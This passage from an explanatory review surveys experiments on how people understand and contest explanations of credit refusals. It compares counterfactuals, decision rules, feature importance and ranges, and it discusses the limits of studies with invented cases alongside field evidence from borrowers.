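People who felt they understood the model tended to answer more questions correctly. But felt understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, so a lender shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey to check whether its letters work. The layout made no clear difference to accuracy, but participants who saw the values on a number line finished the questions in 6 minutes on average, compared with more than 8 for those who read them in sentences.

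Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found a weaker advantage for ranges. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Those who saw range-based counterfactuals estimated prices better than those who saw no explanation, and they let the AI decide more often. Single-value counterfactuals and importance scores had no statistically significant effect, and no type of explanation made people better at predicting the AI's output. Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. The experiment therefore supports ranges over no explanation, but not over other types of explanation, and it tested house-price estimates rather than refusals.

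The results on rules and counterfactuals also depend on the question people have to answer. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people used sets of rules to predict a system's decisions. They were accurate and quick, and found the task easy. When they used the same rules to say what would have changed a decision, they were less accurate, took longer and found it harder. Omar would have the same difficulty if his letter named only his default.

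Upadhyay and colleagues summarize two other experiments that compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which give the cause of a decision. Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions better than no explanation, but no better than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne used the same task and found that counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. Together, these results suggest that a rule or a cause is enough to help people predict a model's decisions, but a counterfactual is more useful for deciding what to do.

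*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested both kinds of explanation in one loan experiment, using rules from the Anchors method and three counterfactuals for each applicant. Participants acted as the lender and decided whether to accept each request. Deciding what to do after a refusal is a different task, so the results can't settle which kind of explanation would help Dana.

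### Does knowing the rule help people object?

In the largest experiment with invented cases, participants decided whether to challenge a refusal. Belton and colleagues, writing for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, showed 8,860 UK adults five credit decisions each: one correct approval, one correct refusal and three wrong refusals. Participants earned money for accepting the correct decisions and challenging the wrong ones.

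Each wrong refusal had a different cause:

- The algorithm used a false record of a debt collection account.
- It considered only the applicant's debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and credit use of 11%.
- It failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicants' details, but the explanations differed. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. Another listed only the features the algorithm used and how important they were. A third combined these two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination. Some of the figures below may be off by one point because of rounding.

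| Explanation | Judged correctly, all five | Challenged: false record | Challenged: one feature only | Challenged: relevant features ignored | Felt the information was sufficient | Felt confident to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 62% | 72% |
| Features used | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 74% | 78% |
| Combination | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 75% | 76% |
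| Combination and rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 78% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt better informed and more confident, but they missed more of the wrong refusals. The explanations shown to the last two groups differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding it cut the share who challenged the single-feature refusal from 71% to 59%.

That rule was a sufficient reason because the number of debt collection accounts alone settled the decision, whatever the applicant earned, just as Omar's recent default settles his. So a true and complete reason for a refusal can make people less likely to object to it. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. They didn't design the experiment to test that idea, but the idea would explain why the rule did little harm when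 the mistake was in the data.

The researchers labeled two of these refusals wrong because their own reading of credit data implied that the applicants would keep up the payments. A participant who thought that a lender may reasonably refuse anyone with recent debt collections had a defensible view but still lost money. The study also used only one example of each kind of error, so the details of that example could have affected the result.

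The false record is a fairer test, because participants could check it against the applicant's details. In every group, at least 92% challenged that refusal. This supports the idea that Dana needs little more than the lender's figures to find the mistake about her card limits. But the participants had the correct details on the same screen, while Dana would have to look up her own. None of the explanations was a counterfactual, so the experiment can't confirm some legal experts' view, described earlier, that counterfactuals are the most useful kind for contesting a decision.

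People who understood one part of a decision didn't always understand another. The groups that learned how important the features were did much better at naming the most important one (83% to 85%, against 67%). But only about a third of the people who saw the rule correctly described the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applicants for manual review, compared with 46% of those who saw only the data. VanNostrand and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which information about feature importance helped people predict a model's behavior but made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

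### How many reasons can people use?

The official commentary on US credit law advises against giving more than four reasons but offers no evidence for this, and these experiments don't provide any. The complete account of Jane's refusal, with about eight facts, was less popular than a sentence with two, but it also included facts that people considered irrelevant. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, the explanations with a rule were longer, but they also gave people different information.

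Some longer explanations did better than shorter ones. Two counterfactuals got more students accepted than a list of three skills did. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people understood more, and felt they understood more, when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one. To find out when another reason stops helping, researchers would have to vary the number of reasons while keeping their relevance the same. They would also need a model with more features. The internship formula and the model behind the range experiment each had only four features, so those experiments can't show how people would cope with a rule that names six of HELOC's 23 features.

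### Paid participants and real applicants

Nearly all the participants were paid online volunteers, and none of them stood to lose a loan. Belton and colleagues had a more representative sample than most, close to the UK population in age and ethnicity, but their participants were still imagining a refusal rather than responding to one they had received.

The differences between participants and real applicants probably bias the results in both directions. Participants had a reason to read every explanation, and fewer than 2% dropped out of the UK experiment, whereas a real applicant may throw the letter away, so the experiments overestimate how many people would understand a letter. But a real applicant has more than a few cents at stake and knows her own finances, so she might notice at once that a suggested change is impossible for her, even if a participant playing a counselor would copy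 it.

Real applicants may also distrust advice that seems strange and ignore it. In the experiment with ranges, VanNostrand and colleagues told people not to rely on their assumptions about lending. Even so, 69 of the 252 participants wrote that they were confused about why the explanation suggested particular values. Some suggestions were counterintuitive, such as asking for a larger loan.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative result is more likely to carry over to real life than a positive one would be, because real applicants face even more circumstances that the model doesn't account for. The argument supports the claim that a counterfactual *can* lead people to a worse plan, since one clear case is enough. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers built the timetable conflict into the tasks and chose how severe it was.

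Experiments with invented cases are most reliable for comparing two letters by how well people can extract a fact from each. If attentive participants can't work out from an explanation what the model would do, busy applicants probably can't either. These experiments are much less reliable for predicting whether someone will spend six months paying off a debt.

### Do borrowers get better results?

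The best field evidence comes from people who already had loans. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2018) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers of the US lender Sallie Mae. Some received messages telling them they could see their FICO score. After a year, this group had higher average scores and was less likely to have an overdue payment and more likely to have a revolving account, such as a credit card.

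This is a real-world improvement, which the experiments with invented cases can't show. But the messages pointed people to a score, not the reasons for a refusal, and the borrowers were not people a lender had just turned down. With a sample that large, even a very small improvement can be statistically significant. The experiment shows that giving borrowers information about their credit can change what they do, but not which kind of explanation works best.

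Taking a sensible action doesn't guarantee a better result either. Someone whose letter mentions a short credit history might take out a credit-builder loan, which is meant to help people establish a record of regular payments. *Credit building or credit crumbling?* (2022) reports a field study in which researchers encouraged randomly chosen people to take one. On average, the loans had no effect on credit scores. Some people's scores rose, but others' fell because they got behind on loans they already had. Whether a score rose or fell depended on how active the person already was with installment loans. If Dana took out such a loan, the extra monthly payment could leave her with less money to pay off her cards.

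Lenders already have to explain their refusals, so they could run the missing experiment. They could send randomly chosen applicants the usual list of reasons and send others the same list with a sufficient reason or a specific target added, then record who reapplies, who gets approved and who repays. The comparison would have to include everyone who received a letter, because those who reapply were probably already the most likely to succeed.
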